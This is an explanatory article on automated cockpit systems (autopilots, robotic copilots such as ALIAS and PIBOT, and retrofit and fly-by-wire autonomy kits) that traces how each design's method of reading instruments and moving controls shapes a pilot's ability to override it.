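# Automated control of aircraft systems from the cockpit, and how pilots keep the ability to override it

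## What cockpit automation already controls

Cockpit automation is equipment that does work the pilots would otherwise do by hand. On a modern airliner it holds height and heading, sets engine thrust, follows a stored route for hours and can land the aircraft at suitably equipped runways. Light aircraft carry much of it too, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote the *Advanced Avionics Handbook* (2009) for general aviation, roughly all civil flying outside the airlines. Chialastri writes in *Automation in Aviation* that automation has helped lower the accident rate but has also caused new types of accident.

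Pilots still operate much of the aircraft themselves, but developers are building onboard systems to take over this work. The equipment already in an aircraft strongly affects what such a system can do and how a pilot can override it (stop, replace or outweigh its commands).

### The crew and the equipment

An airliner normally has two pilots. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), FAA guidance aimed mainly at airlines, defines their roles. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. The captain may hold either role, and the pilots can swap mid-flight with a spoken handover and acceptance. According to the FAA, the pilot flying is still flying the aircraft when the autopilot is on, and should hand over control before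 turning to anything distracting.

The pilot monitoring can also override the pilot flying. Under a procedure the FAA outlines, if the aircraft drifts high on the approach and the pilot flying does not respond to two successive callouts, the pilot monitoring announces "I have control, going around", takes over and abandons the landing. The FAA's document is advisory, but *Pilot monitoring* (2013), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, says that at US airlines every pilot who sits at the controls without flying must monitor.

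The FAA defines an autopilot as a system, including its sensors, that automatically controls an aircraft in pitch (nose up or down), roll (wings level or banked) and in some cases yaw (nose left or right). The autopilot compares the heading or altitude its sensors measure with the value the crew has selected, and moves the control surfaces until the two match. An autothrottle adjusts engine thrust in the same way to reach a commanded speed.

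The autopilot and autothrottle have to work together because an aircraft's speed depends on both pitch and thrust. In level cruise, the autopilot uses pitch to hold altitude while the autothrottle uses thrust to hold speed. In a climb, the autothrottle typically sets a fixed climb thrust, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. Each arrangement is a mode, and the flight mode annunciator, a strip on the pilots' displays, shows which modes are active. A third device, the flight director, only draws cues on the display for a pilot to follow by hand. An FAA rule proposal grouped all three as flight guidance functions.

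The flight management computer supplies this equipment with its targets. It stores the route, estimates the aircraft's position, and calculates speeds and the point where the descent should begin. Gawron's review *Automation in Aviation* (2019) reports that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels of automation: hand flying, the autopilot with the crew using flight guidance for short periods, and the autopilot with the flight management computer for hours at a time.

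Fly-by-wire computers sit between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. They turn the pilot's inputs into electrical commands and keep working when the autopilot is off, so even hand flying on these aircraft passes through software. In many designs, the software also keeps the aircraft within certain limits, which is called envelope protection. The crew-alerting system monitors the engines, hydraulics, electrics and other systems, and displays faults in order of urgency. On many aircraft types, it also displays the matching checklist. The pilots generally still operate the switches themselves.

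### One ordinary flight

Before departure, the pilots load the route, decide when to start each engine, and start it with a switch or lever. On most modern types, the engine's computer then meters the fuel and times the ignition. The pilots set the flaps, the panels that extend from the wing for extra lift at low speed, with a separate lever, and they taxi the aircraft manually.

For take-off, the pilot flying advances the thrust levers and the autothrottle adjusts them to the calculated setting. The pilot flying steers along the runway and raises the nose by hand. Once the aircraft is climbing, the pilot flying calls for the landing gear to come up and the pilot monitoring moves the lever. They then retract the flaps in stages. For any change of configuration, the FAA recommends that the pilot flying give a command and that whoever acts on it acknowledge it.

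The autopilot can take over soon after that. For decades, regulators have had to decide how soon to allow it. FAA (1997) set the minimum height at 200 feet or the flight manual's figure, whichever was higher, for aircraft types without their own evaluation report. FAA (1997) also noted that automatic flight from the start of the take-off would require amending the rules.

Climb and cruise are the most automated parts of a flight. The flight management computer sends targets to the autopilot and autothrottle, and a separate controller regulates cabin pressure. The pilots talk to air traffic control, check the fuel and decide whether to fly around a storm. The computer calculates where the descent should begin, but on common airliner types the aircraft stays level past that point unless a pilot has selected a lower altitude.

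During the approach, the autopilot can follow radio beams that mark the runway centreline and the glide slope, the correct angle of descent to the runway. Pilots still operate the gear and flaps with levers, and the FAA advises airlines to tie each of these actions to a specific event, such as lowering the gear on reaching the glide slope. Pilots make most landings by hand. They use autoland, which flies the approach through touchdown, mainly in poor visibility, and they still set the gear and flaps themselves. Emergency autoland is a separate, newer system that also chooses the airport. After touchdown, the wing spoilers rise and the automatic brakes slow the wheels if the crew armed them beforehand. A pilot selects reverse thrust, taxis in, sets the parking brake and shuts down the engines.

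When something breaks, the crew does even more of the work. Some responses are automatic, such as when a generator fails and the electrical system ordinarily shifts the load to another. But in an engine fire, the alerting system sounds a bell and displays a message, and the pilots do nearly everything else. They close the thrust lever, cut off the fuel, pull the fire handle, discharge the extinguisher and choose somewhere to land.

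Automation continuously keeps the aircraft on its path and at its speed, while the crew still performs most one-off actions. Automatic brakes and spoilers are exceptions, though a pilot arms them in advance and each does a single thing.

### What a cockpit management system adds

A cockpit management system is an onboard system that monitors the aircraft and, unlike the equipment above, chooses actions and operates several aircraft systems.

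FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) describes flightpath management as the planning, execution and assurance of the guidance and control of an aircraft's trajectory and energy. The autopilot, autothrottle and flight management computer are all used for this. Fuel valves, generators and fire extinguishers mostly fall outside it. In the engine fire above, an autopilot would keep holding the selected heading. A cockpit management system would register the fire signal, select the fire procedure, operate the fuel and fire controls (or request permission to), pick an airport, enter the new route, and lower the flaps and gear during the approach.

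An autopilot chooses control movements many times a second to reach a target set by a pilot or by the route a pilot loaded. A management system chooses among courses of action, such as continuing, diverting or shutting something down. The distinction is a little blurred, because a flight management computer already calculates its own descent point, and a designer could add functions to it one at a time until it counted as a management system.

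Even a sophisticated warning system may leave control of the aircraft to the pilot. The UK CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, describes enhanced ground proximity warning as a warning device that uses digital terrain maps to look ahead of the aircraft. It can detect a mountain on the present path, but the pilot has to pull up.

A remotely piloted aircraft is distinguished by where its pilot sits, not by how much of its control is automated. The pilot commands it over a radio link, and its onboard systems may select very few actions themselves. A cockpit management system may select many actions even with two pilots sitting in front of it. An aircraft can also be both remotely piloted and highly automated.

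Engineers can write a cockpit management system's rules by hand, as they do for conventional avionics, so the system does not have to use artificial intelligence. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, AI already supports many commercial operations, but manufacturers must meet the certification standards for flight-critical systems before AI can move beyond decision support.

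### Ten levels, then four functions

These devices can be ranked by how autonomous they are. The best-known scale of this kind comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not. The ten steps below follow the 2000 restatement, which Gawron reproduces.

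| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
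| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

Level 5 automation needs approval before it acts (control by consent), while Level 6 automation acts unless someone stops it in time (control by veto).

The list measures several things at once. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the human sees, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern reporting. A machine that acts freely and reports everything to the crew scores lower than one that acts freely and reports nothing, though both have the same power over the aircraft.

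Critics also complained that the levels gave no guidance on how to use them in design, though *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that the original was never intended to provide any. Other scales followed, including Endsley and Kiris's five levels in 1995 and, much more recently, the European regulator EASA's levels for AI. Gawron recounts that Wiener had already suggested in 1987 that how much a computer monitors and how much it controls are separate dimensions.

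*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) took the separation further by dividing what automation does into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The paper keeps the ten-step list as a scale for the decision function. Save (2014), writing on air traffic management and aviation, supports the split by distinguishing between extending a person's ability to monitor something and replacing the person in an action, as automatic brakes do.

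Applied to three cockpit systems, the model gives profiles roughly like these. Another analyst might move some entries a step.

| System | Acquires information | Analyses it | Decides | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced ground proximity warning | High: position, height, terrain map | High: projects the path against the terrain | Limited: selects an alert and, if urgent, one response (pull up) | None |
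| Autopilot with flight management computer | High for navigation, little on other systems | High for position and path | Low: the crew supplies route and altitudes | High for control surfaces and thrust; none for gear, flaps or fuel |
| Cockpit management system working by consent | High across many systems | High across many systems | Level 5: selects a course of action and waits for approval | High after approval, switches included |

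A Flight Safety Foundation article places automation for pilots in the middle of an eight-level scale, at the level where the system carries out its suggestion automatically. The closest match in the ten-step list is level 7, and the management system in the table is at level 5. By that measure, an ordinary autopilot, which cannot lower the landing gear, is more autonomous than a system that can shut down an engine and divert the aircraft once a pilot agrees. The level reflects how freely a system acts but not how much of the aircraft it can control.

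The single number also leaves out what matters for override. Moving the management system from consent to veto raises it by only one level, but reverses what happens when a busy or incapacitated pilot does not answer. The engine stays on under consent and shuts down under veto. A pilot who does answer may be relying entirely on information the system has acquired and analysed. A pilot who approves an engine shutdown because the system reports a fire controls the decision, but can check the reason only if the cockpit has another source of fire warning.

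## How a system reads the aircraft and operates its controls

A cockpit management system must monitor what the aircraft is doing and operate its controls. Most aircraft are designed for a person to do this, reading dials and screens and using levers, knobs and switches. Developers have found three ways for a system to do the same work. A robot can sit in the cockpit and use it as a pilot does. An installer can attach motors to the existing controls and add sensors. Or the system can exchange data directly with the aircraft's digital avionics, without physically moving the cockpit controls. Some designs combine these methods.

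How a system operates the controls also affects what a pilot has to do to override it. The pilot may have to pull against a robot's grip or a motor, or rely on a flight control computer to give the pilot's input priority.

### A robot that uses the cockpit

Aurora Flight Sciences, a Virginia company, built a robotic copilot for the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Siri, Land the Plane*, DARPA wanted a system that engineers could add to any existing military aircraft within 30 days, without extensive modification or a new flight control system.

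*Aircrew automation system and method* (Duda, Tylko and colleagues, 2020), a patent owned by Aurora, describes how such a system could work. Several small cameras, for example three or more, point at the instrument panel. They give the software a sharper image than a single camera would and some protection against glare. The software reads the airspeed, altitude and other values and combines them with data from its own satellite and inertial navigation equipment. Before the system flies a new aircraft type, it also needs the cockpit layout, the operating limits, the checklists and a model of how the aircraft flies.

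In this design, an arm with a gripper holds the stick or yoke. A separate device operates the switches and knobs by sliding a tool across the panel in two directions, like a pen plotter. The tool has one attachment for switches and another for knobs.

The pilot directs the system through a tablet or by voice. The tablet can list the flight's tasks and let the pilot assign each to the human or the machine. Duke University's *Task Allocation for ALIAS (Automated Labor In-Cockpit Automation System)* describes a project to work out how to divide the tasks for Aurora, taking account of workload, timing and what each side can do. Duda and colleagues suggest restricting speech recognition to the standard phrases crews already use, so the system is less likely to miss a command or enter the wrong mode. The tablet also shows the checklist and ticks off an item when the cameras detect that someone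 has completed it.

A later Aurora patent, *Aircrew automation system and method with integrated imaging and force sensing modalities* (Bosworth, Jensen and Reagan, 2022), adds a way for the robot to check its actions using a camera and a force sensor on its arm. To change heading, for example, the system reads the current heading, calculates the change it needs and turns the knob while measuring the force. It then reads the heading again and, if it differs from the command, calculates a second correction. The software can also compare the measured force with stored values for each control to help identify what the arm is touching.

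This check depends on which reading the robot uses. An autopilot panel typically has a window showing the selected heading, while the compass display shows the actual one. If the autopilot is not in its heading mode, a robot can turn the heading knob to 270 degrees and read 270 in the window while the aircraft keeps flying north. The robot has to read the compass some seconds later to confirm that the aircraft has turned.

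A pilot sitting beside the arm still has working controls. Where the two yokes are linked, a pilot pulling on the left one also pulls against the gripper on the right, and can overpower the arm if it is weaker. A designer can limit the arm's strength, or make it let go when the force sensor detects resistance. Cutting the arm's power may not free the yoke, because the gripper could stay closed around it.

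Duda and colleagues also describe a version with the opposite arrangement, in which software that detects an anomaly in the pilot's behaviour adjusts control of the aircraft by itself. They write in the patent that the system could "take back control of the aircraft through robotic actuators". The same arm could therefore assist the pilot or act as a check on the pilot, depending on the software.

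A patent shows what its inventors claim, which may differ from what they have built, but Aurora did test parts of ALIAS on real aircraft. Aurora Flight Sciences' *Robotic Co-Pilot Autonomously Flies and Lands a Simulated Boeing 737* (2017) lists the Diamond DA42 (a light twin), the Cessna 208 Caravan (a single-engine turboprop), the UH-1 helicopter and the DHC-2 Beaver. In some aircraft the robot gripped the yoke, and in others Aurora installed more extensive cameras. The heaviest version, in the Caravan, weighed 250 pounds.

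On the DA42, ALIAS carried out cockpit procedures in flight. With a safety pilot overseeing, it also made what Aurora called a fully automated landing at "a simulated site at 3,000 ft", which seems to mean an imaginary runway in mid-air.

### The simulated 737 landing

Aurora's best-known demonstration took place in a Boeing 737-800 simulator at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center in Massachusetts. Aurora announced it in May 2017 as a way to respond to pilot incapacitation. The robotic arm turned dials and flipped switches on the autopilot and autoland panels, and a camera on the arm verified the settings. The arm also moved the throttles and, after touchdown, engaged reverse thrust on one engine at a time.

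The 44-pound robot set up the 737's own autoland, much as a pilot would, and the autoland flew the landing. Jessica Duda, who managed the programme at Aurora, told Smithsonian Magazine that "we interfaced directly with the autopilot", unlike in the aircraft where the arm held the yoke. The demonstration is good evidence that a robot can operate the panels of an unfamiliar cockpit in the right order, but much weaker evidence that a robot could land a 737 whose autoland had failed, or land one at a runway without the radio beams that autoland normally needs.

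Some viewers of the video questioned the value of a robot that moved so slowly. Duda replied that Aurora was being cautious because it had never used the robot in that situation, and that the robot could move much faster. Speed matters in an engine fire, though probably less when setting up a landing several minutes ahead.

### A humanoid pilot

Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, have copied the human pilot more closely with PIBOT, a humanoid robot that sits in the seat and uses its arms and hands. *Design of pilot robot and its control algorithm* (2016), a master's thesis, describes an early version. In the X-Plane flight simulator, the robot flew a model of a Comanche light aircraft, taking off from Yeosu airport and landing there.

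By 2023 the robot could start the engine, taxi, take off, cruise and land, again in a simulator, according to KAIST's *Professor Shim Hyun-Chul(Principal Investigators), Professor Kim Min-Jun, and Collaborative Research Team*. The robot reads the cockpit through cameras and needs no modification to the aircraft. The team also wanted it to use language models to learn procedures from manuals written for people. KAIST planned to try it in a real light aircraft and expected to finish the project in 2026.

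In a more recent demonstration, PIBOT operated a ship's wheel. In KAIST's *Prof. David Hyunchul Shim’s Team Successfully Demonstrates Naval Vessel Steering*, an officer at a South Korean navy training simulator told the robot to apply five degrees of left rudder and steady on a heading of 330 degrees. PIBOT repeated the order, turned the wheel, and announced completion when the vessel reached the heading. PIBOT therefore based its report on the ship's response, which is a better test than the position of the wheel. This first stage was on land, with sea trials still to come, although KAIST describes it as an experiment in "a real naval environment".

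PIBOT's hands can reach any control a person can. Opposing it would be much like opposing another pilot at the dual controls, except that a human copilot knows to let go on hearing "I have control", whereas the robot's designers would have to build that response in.

### Motors on the existing controls

An autopilot moves the controls with servos, motors that drive a control to a commanded position. A retrofit can add servos to controls that the original autopilot did not operate, and let a new computer command all the servos.

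Aurora had taken this route before ALIAS with its Centaur system, which moved the main flight controls of a DA42 mechanically and carried its own avionics. An operator could direct the flight from a laptop in the back seat, and Aurora could remove the equipment without affecting the aircraft's original certification. Duda and colleagues say they moved towards cameras and a portable robot because Centaur's installers had to cut into wiring in a way specific to the DA42, the hardware did not transfer to other aircraft, and the pilot on board could not direct the flight plan.

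Merlin, a company in Boston, is fitting its Merlin Pilot to the Cessna Caravan. Its chief engineer told Aerospace Testing International that the team replaced the old instrument panel and avionics with new ones. The air data computer, inertial navigation system, heading system and radar altimeter send the aircraft's speed, position, direction and height to the flight control computer, so the system does not need a camera to read the dials.

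*Civil & Military Certification Programs* (Trank, 2024), a set of slides from Merlin, shows which controls the company planned to motorise. The elevator, rudder, ailerons, elevator trim and engine power lever have servos. The flaps, aileron trim and rudder trim have only position sensors, which feed a check of the aircraft's configuration before take-off. With that design, the computer can detect that one of these is set wrongly for take-off, but a person apparently has to move it.

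The slides also state that the Caravan keeps its conventional flight controls, so a pilot can feel a servo move the yoke and pull against it. Autopilot servos in light aircraft often drive the controls through a clutch that slips under enough force, and a pilot can also disconnect the servo or cut its power. A servo can measure the position of its own motor, but a sensor on the control surface confirms more reliably that the surface has moved, because the linkage between the motor and the surface can slip or break.

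CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a flight a reporter took in the Caravan from Quonset State Airport in Rhode Island in May 2026. A test pilot sat in the left seat with his hands off the controls during take-off. The system listened to a mock air traffic controller and replied over the radio in a synthetic voice. When the test pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft began turning to its new course. It later flew the final approach in a slight crosswind and continued through touchdown.

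The turn was an example of control by consent, but the pilot approved only the change of course, not each movement of the controls. On the approach, the system made many small corrections by itself, as any autopilot would. The spoken step lets the pilot catch a misheard instruction before the aircraft acts on it, provided the pilot was also listening to the controller.

The flight demonstrated automatic control from take-off to touchdown in an aircraft labelled experimental, but Merlin does not yet have civil approval to sell that function. In October 2024, the company's slides gave the last quarter of 2025 as the planned date for approval. Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, reports that New Zealand's civil aviation authority completed the third stage of its software review only in August 2026. That stage covered testing of the flight control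 computer and the communication system that turns spoken headings, altitudes and speeds into flight commands. New Zealand leads the work, and the FAA participates so that it can consider approving the system in the United States. Merlin also said it had agreed with the New Zealand authority on what evidence the language-processing functions will require, but it has not yet supplied all of that evidence.

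Merlin's military work on the aircraft itself is at an earlier stage. Merlin (2026) announced in June that it had passed the critical design review for the C-130J, a four-engine military transport, under a contract with US Special Operations Command. Ground tests and flight demonstrations were still to come, although the 2024 slides had scheduled the demonstration flights for the third quarter of 2025. In November, *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program* (Ryan, 2026) reported a further order to move the programme towards those tests. CNN describes the contract as worth more than $100 million, but Merlin gives that figure as a ceiling, so the military may spend much less.

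A military flight approval would not show that the system meets civil certification requirements either. Trank explains that the US armed services can accept a design that falls short of a requirement if they judge the risk acceptable for a particular mission, while civil certification follows federal rules much more strictly.

Reliable Robotics is also working on the Caravan. Goldstein's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot* reports that the company has flown one with no pilot as a demonstration and hopes to certify its "continuous autopilot" as a retrofit.

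### A direct connection to the avionics

On an aircraft with digital avionics, the displays receive their numbers as data, and a management system can connect to the same data to avoid misreading a dial in bad light. Duda and colleagues include this as an alternative to cameras but warn that it would probably require changes to the aircraft or its wiring. A faulty sensor may still send a wrong value to both the display and the management system.

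If the aircraft is also fly-by-wire, the system can send its commands to the flight control computers. ALIAS reached the US Army this way.

Aviation Today's *Aurora Proves Robot Co-Pilot can Fly a Boeing 737* reports that DARPA chose Aurora and Lockheed Martin for the first two phases of ALIAS, then gave the third to Sikorsky, Lockheed's helicopter subsidiary, in January 2017. The award came four months before Aurora announced its 737 landing. AIN's *Aurora Eyes Future of Robotic Copilot Technologies* (2017) reported that Aurora had finished its DARPA-funded research by September.

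According to DARPA's *Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System*, a Black Hawk helicopter fitted with Sikorsky's MATRIX system flew over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in February 2022 with nobody on board. The demonstration ran from preflight checks to an autonomous landing and included responses to simulated failures, according to Jamison (2026) in *DARPA Transfers Autonomous Black Hawk System to Army for Operational Testing*. It covered more functions than Aurora's demonstration in the 737 simulator, and it used a real aircraft.

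In 2025, the Army and Sikorsky installed fly-by-wire controls and MATRIX in an experimental Black Hawk, the H-60Mx (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy suite integrated on UH-60MX Black Hawk helicopter for U.S. Army*). Sikorsky also took an optionally piloted Black Hawk to a military exercise that year. A soldier who was not a pilot directed it from a tablet on cargo flights and simulated medical evacuations (AVweb, *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk*).

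The Army received the H-60Mx in March 2026, a handover that DARPA (2026) called the capstone of ALIAS. The U.S. Army (2026) said the helicopter could fly with a pilot aboard, under supervision from a ground station, or completely on its own, and that months of testing would follow. The Army hopes to develop a kit for its hundreds of Black Hawks. In April, Defense Daily's *Army’s Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75* reported that the Army was also using the helicopter to prepare for autonomy on a future tiltrotor.

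Sikorsky has since planned other uses for the software. Military Embedded Systems' *Autonomy software to be integrated into uncrewed logistics aircraft* reports a plan to put MATRIX into BETA Technologies' MV250, and Aviation Week's *Sikorsky Outlines New Black Hawk Upgrade Plans* lists autonomy software among the changes meant to keep the Black Hawk in service past 2050. The H-60Mx is still a test aircraft.

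The H-60Mx has a new flight control system, which DARPA had set out to avoid adding. The Army still describes the MATRIX package as a kit, but its installation on this aircraft was accompanied by the replacement of the mechanical controls. A robot arm requires almost no changes to the aircraft, but it has to work in a cockpit designed for human hands. Fly-by-wire gives software much more direct access to the controls but requires rebuilding part of the aircraft.

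Fly-by-wire also changes how a pilot can override the management system. The pilot's stick and the management system both send electrical signals to the flight control computers, so pulling harder overrides the system only if the designers have programmed the computers to treat a strong pull as an override. The pilot can't simply switch off the computers, because the pilot's own commands pass through them. A disconnect has to remove the management system's commands without disabling the flight control computers.

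### Lowering the landing gear

Lowering the landing gear shows how much can go wrong between a command and its result. Of the aircraft above, the DA42, the 737 and the C-130J have retractable gear. The example does not apply to the Caravan, the Beaver and the Black Hawk, which have fixed wheels, or to the UH-1, which normally has skids.

When a pilot on a typical airliner moves the gear lever down, a valve sends hydraulic pressure to the gear. Hooks release the legs, the legs swing out, and a lock engages on each one. A sensor at each lock then turns on a green light in the cockpit. If a leg is unlocked at touchdown, it may collapse, even if the lever is down.

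When the management system calls for the landing gear to be lowered, the robot first reads the airspeed, because every retractable gear has a maximum speed for extension. Its camera finds the lever, and the arm pulls it out of its notch and moves it down. The force sensor detects when the lever reaches its stop, and the camera confirms the lever's position. The robot must then wait for the three green lights to come on. If one stays dark, that leg may be unlocked or the bulb may have failed. The 737-800 has a second set of gear lights on the overhead panel that can help show which is the case, provided the robot has a camera that can see them. A pilot who disagrees can hold the lever or move it back.

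If a retrofit motor moves the landing gear lever, a position sensor can show that the lever is down, but not that the gear is down and locked. The installer has to provide that information separately, for instance by wiring the computer to the lock sensors. The pilot can move the lever against the motor if the motor's clutch slips, or can disconnect the motor first, as long as the gearing does not hold the lever in place once the power is off.

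A direct connection could bypass the lever. The management system would send an electrical command to the gear's controller and read the lock sensors as data. On many aircraft, the controller accepts commands only from the lever, so the installer would have to add a second input. The gear could then be down while the lever is still up, which would mislead a pilot who glanced at the lever. If the pilot disconnected the management system, the controller might follow the lever again and raise the gear. The designer has to prevent this, either by moving the lever to match the gear or by making the controller hold the gear where it is until a pilot moves the lever.

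The available signals differ in how much they prove, whichever route the command takes.

| Signal | What it confirms | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The arm or motor has finished its movement | The actuator moved | The gripper slipped or the linkage broke |
| The controller has acknowledged an electrical command | The message arrived | The controller has not acted on it |
| The lever is down | The cockpit control is in the right position | There is no hydraulic pressure, or a leg has jammed |
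| A lock sensor reports "locked" on every leg | The gear is probably safe for landing | A sensor or its wiring is faulty |

A system that ticks the checklist item when it detects the lever moving stops at the third row. Duda and colleagues' rule is to mark an item complete once the cameras detect its completion, which would work well here only if "completion" means three green lights.

The system also needs a plan for when an expected light never comes on. Bosworth and colleagues' method of acting, reading again and correcting suits a heading knob, which can be turned a little further without harm. It suits landing gear less well, since moving the lever up and down again may make a jammed leg worse, and it cannot work for a fire extinguisher that has already discharged. For these actions, the software should stop after the first failed check and tell the pilot what it moved and what did not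 respond. If the gear has not extended, the next step on many aircraft is a separate emergency system, often a handle that releases the gear to fall under its own weight. Software connected only to the normal lever would have to leave that step to the pilot.

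## How the system decides what to do

If the landing gear does not lock down, a cockpit management system has to choose between moving the lever again, using the emergency release and leaving the problem to the pilot. To decide, it estimates the aircraft's state, diagnoses the fault, selects a procedure, checks that the preconditions for the next step are met, acts, and observes the result. It repeats this loop, revising the diagnosis if the result does not fit it.

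Engineers have built this loop from fixed rules, stored expert knowledge, planning software and, most recently, language models like those behind chatbots. The method affects which emergencies the system can handle and how easily a pilot can spot its mistakes in time to override it.

### Once round the loop

If the left engine of a Piper PA-44 Seminole, a light twin, loses power in cruise, the system first has to estimate the aircraft's state. A single instrument, such as the tachometer, may mislead it. The Seminole's propellers adjust their blade angle to hold a constant speed, so the airflow can keep a dead engine turning at nearly normal rpm. Falling airspeed and a swing of the nose to the left are better evidence of the failure.

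The diagnosis must identify which engine has failed and why. An empty tank, ice in the carburettor and a broken part can all look alike at first. Sometimes the quickest way to narrow down the possibilities is to make a harmless change and watch the result. For example, pilots of light twin-engine aircraft learn to close the throttle of the engine they suspect. If nothing changes, they have found the dead engine. If the aircraft loses more power, they open the throttle again.

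The system then selects a procedure. If the aircraft has enough height, the system can try to restart the engine, for example by turning on a fuel pump. Otherwise it should secure the engine by cutting off the fuel and feathering the propeller, which means turning the blades edge-on to the airflow to reduce drag. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Piper's procedure, which has the pilot identify and verify the failed engine before trying to restart or secure it. A system that skips this check could feather the propeller of the good engine and leave the aircraft with no working engine.

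After acting, the system checks that the drag has fallen and that the remaining engine is holding the aircraft up. If either check fails, the diagnosis may be wrong.

### Fixed rules

The simplest way to program the loop is with rules of the form "if this reading, then that action". A state machine organises such rules into stages and defines what moves the system from one stage to the next. In an engine fire, the stages might be "fuel cut off", "extinguisher discharged" and "fire out". If the warning persisted after the first extinguisher, the system would discharge a second.

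Of the methods here, fixed rules make decisions easiest to explain, because the system can display the exact rule it applied and the reading that triggered it. Engineers can also test every path through a small state machine before the aircraft flies. But the rules cover only the situations their author anticipated.

A pilot writing for AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, found such a gap in an ordinary checklist. In flight, a message warned that the position of the flaps did not match their lever, which was up. The checklist called for resetting a circuit breaker and, if that failed, preparing to land without flaps. It omitted the obvious danger that the flaps might be partly extended at a speed that could damage them. The pilot slowed down anyway, which software following the checklist exactly would not have done.

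### Pilot's Associate and its successor

In the 1980s, developers tried to capture more of this judgement in expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge as a large set of rules and apply those that fit the facts. Boeing studied one for airliners under an FAA contract. *Pilot Executive Project-PILEX* (1985) describes a "flight status monitor" that would alert the crew to deviations and guide them through abnormal situations.

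Pilot's Associate was a joint programme of DARPA and the US Air Force. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) presents it as a network of cooperating expert systems to help fighter pilots manage information and control the aircraft. Banks and Lizza, who helped run the programme for the Air Force, describe its five parts in *Pilot's Associate* (1991). One assessed the outside world and another the aircraft's own systems. A tactics planner dealt with immediate threats, a mission planner worked out how those threats affected the wider plan, and an interface linked the other four parts to the pilot.

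*A blackboard approach for diagnosis in Pilot's Associate* (Pomeroy and Irving, 1990) describes the part of Pilot's Associate that monitored the aircraft's systems. A blackboard is a shared store where separate programs post partial conclusions for the others to use. For example, one program might post that fuel flow has dropped and another that the valve should be open, so a third can conclude that the valve has stuck.

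Lockheed demonstrated its version of the Pilot's Associate in a cockpit simulation in March 1988. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a history of three DARPA projects, the software found and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, produced a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes of work, but the developers expected faster computers to close that gap.

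Other problems lasted longer. Each expert system pursued its own objective, so the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. Lockheed responded with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the software infer the pilot's goals and fit its advice to them. But the software still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would lead, and by about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach operational cockpits. Banks and Lizza, quoted by Good Science Project, also reported a lack of techniques for verifying and validating knowledge-based systems. Predicting what hundreds of rules will do together is much harder than judging whether any one of them is sensible.

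The US Army continued the idea in its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million programme for an attack and scout helicopter. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes how it tracked the crew's intentions. The software held a network of all the tasks the helicopter could perform and compared the pilots' actions with it. If a pilot began evasive manoeuvres and swung a weapon round, the software could infer that someone was shooting at the helicopter, even if no sensor had detected the attack. The software would then rearrange the displays for a fight.

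Four small lit buttons on each pilot's panel showed the software's estimate of the current mission phase and of the most important task for each pilot and for the software itself. A pilot could correct an estimate by pressing its button. The buttons let pilots see a mistaken estimate before it had caused much trouble, a feature the original Pilot's Associate lacked.

Eight pilots tried the system in a simulator in 1998. They rated their workload at 46 points with the associate and 57 with the same advanced equipment alone. They also said it sometimes treated their actions as a response to a threat when they meant to fly past. All eight still left every display function on, though they could have switched any of them off. The simulator version did not divide tasks between the crew and the automation, so the trial is much stronger evidence for software that arranges a pilot's displays than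 for software that operates the aircraft.

### Automated planners

A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to the goal. An engineer describes each available action by its preconditions and effects.

For landing gear, the goal is to lock every leg. Moving the lever does this only if there is hydraulic pressure. Without pressure, the planner selects another action with the same effect, the emergency release. If the release has a speed limit and the aircraft is above it, the planner adds slowing down as an earlier step, without needing a rule written for that combination.

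The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had six planners, one each for route, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance. They made suggestions that the crew could accept or ignore.

A planner can show why each step is in the plan and which later step depends on it. However, it relies on an engineer's description of what each action does, and that description may be incomplete. If the engineer forgot that switching off a power supply also silences the radio, the planner will switch off the supply without accounting for the loss of the radio. Searching for a plan also takes longer as the number of actions and uncertainties grows, and a pilot with a failed engine may have little time to wait.

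### Language models as agents

A language model is software that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A developer can turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools that read an instrument or set a switch. The model receives a description of the situation, calls a tool, receives the result and decides what to do next. It can do this without a programmer having written out the procedure. It can also take instructions in ordinary language and combine knowledge in ways that nobody scripted.

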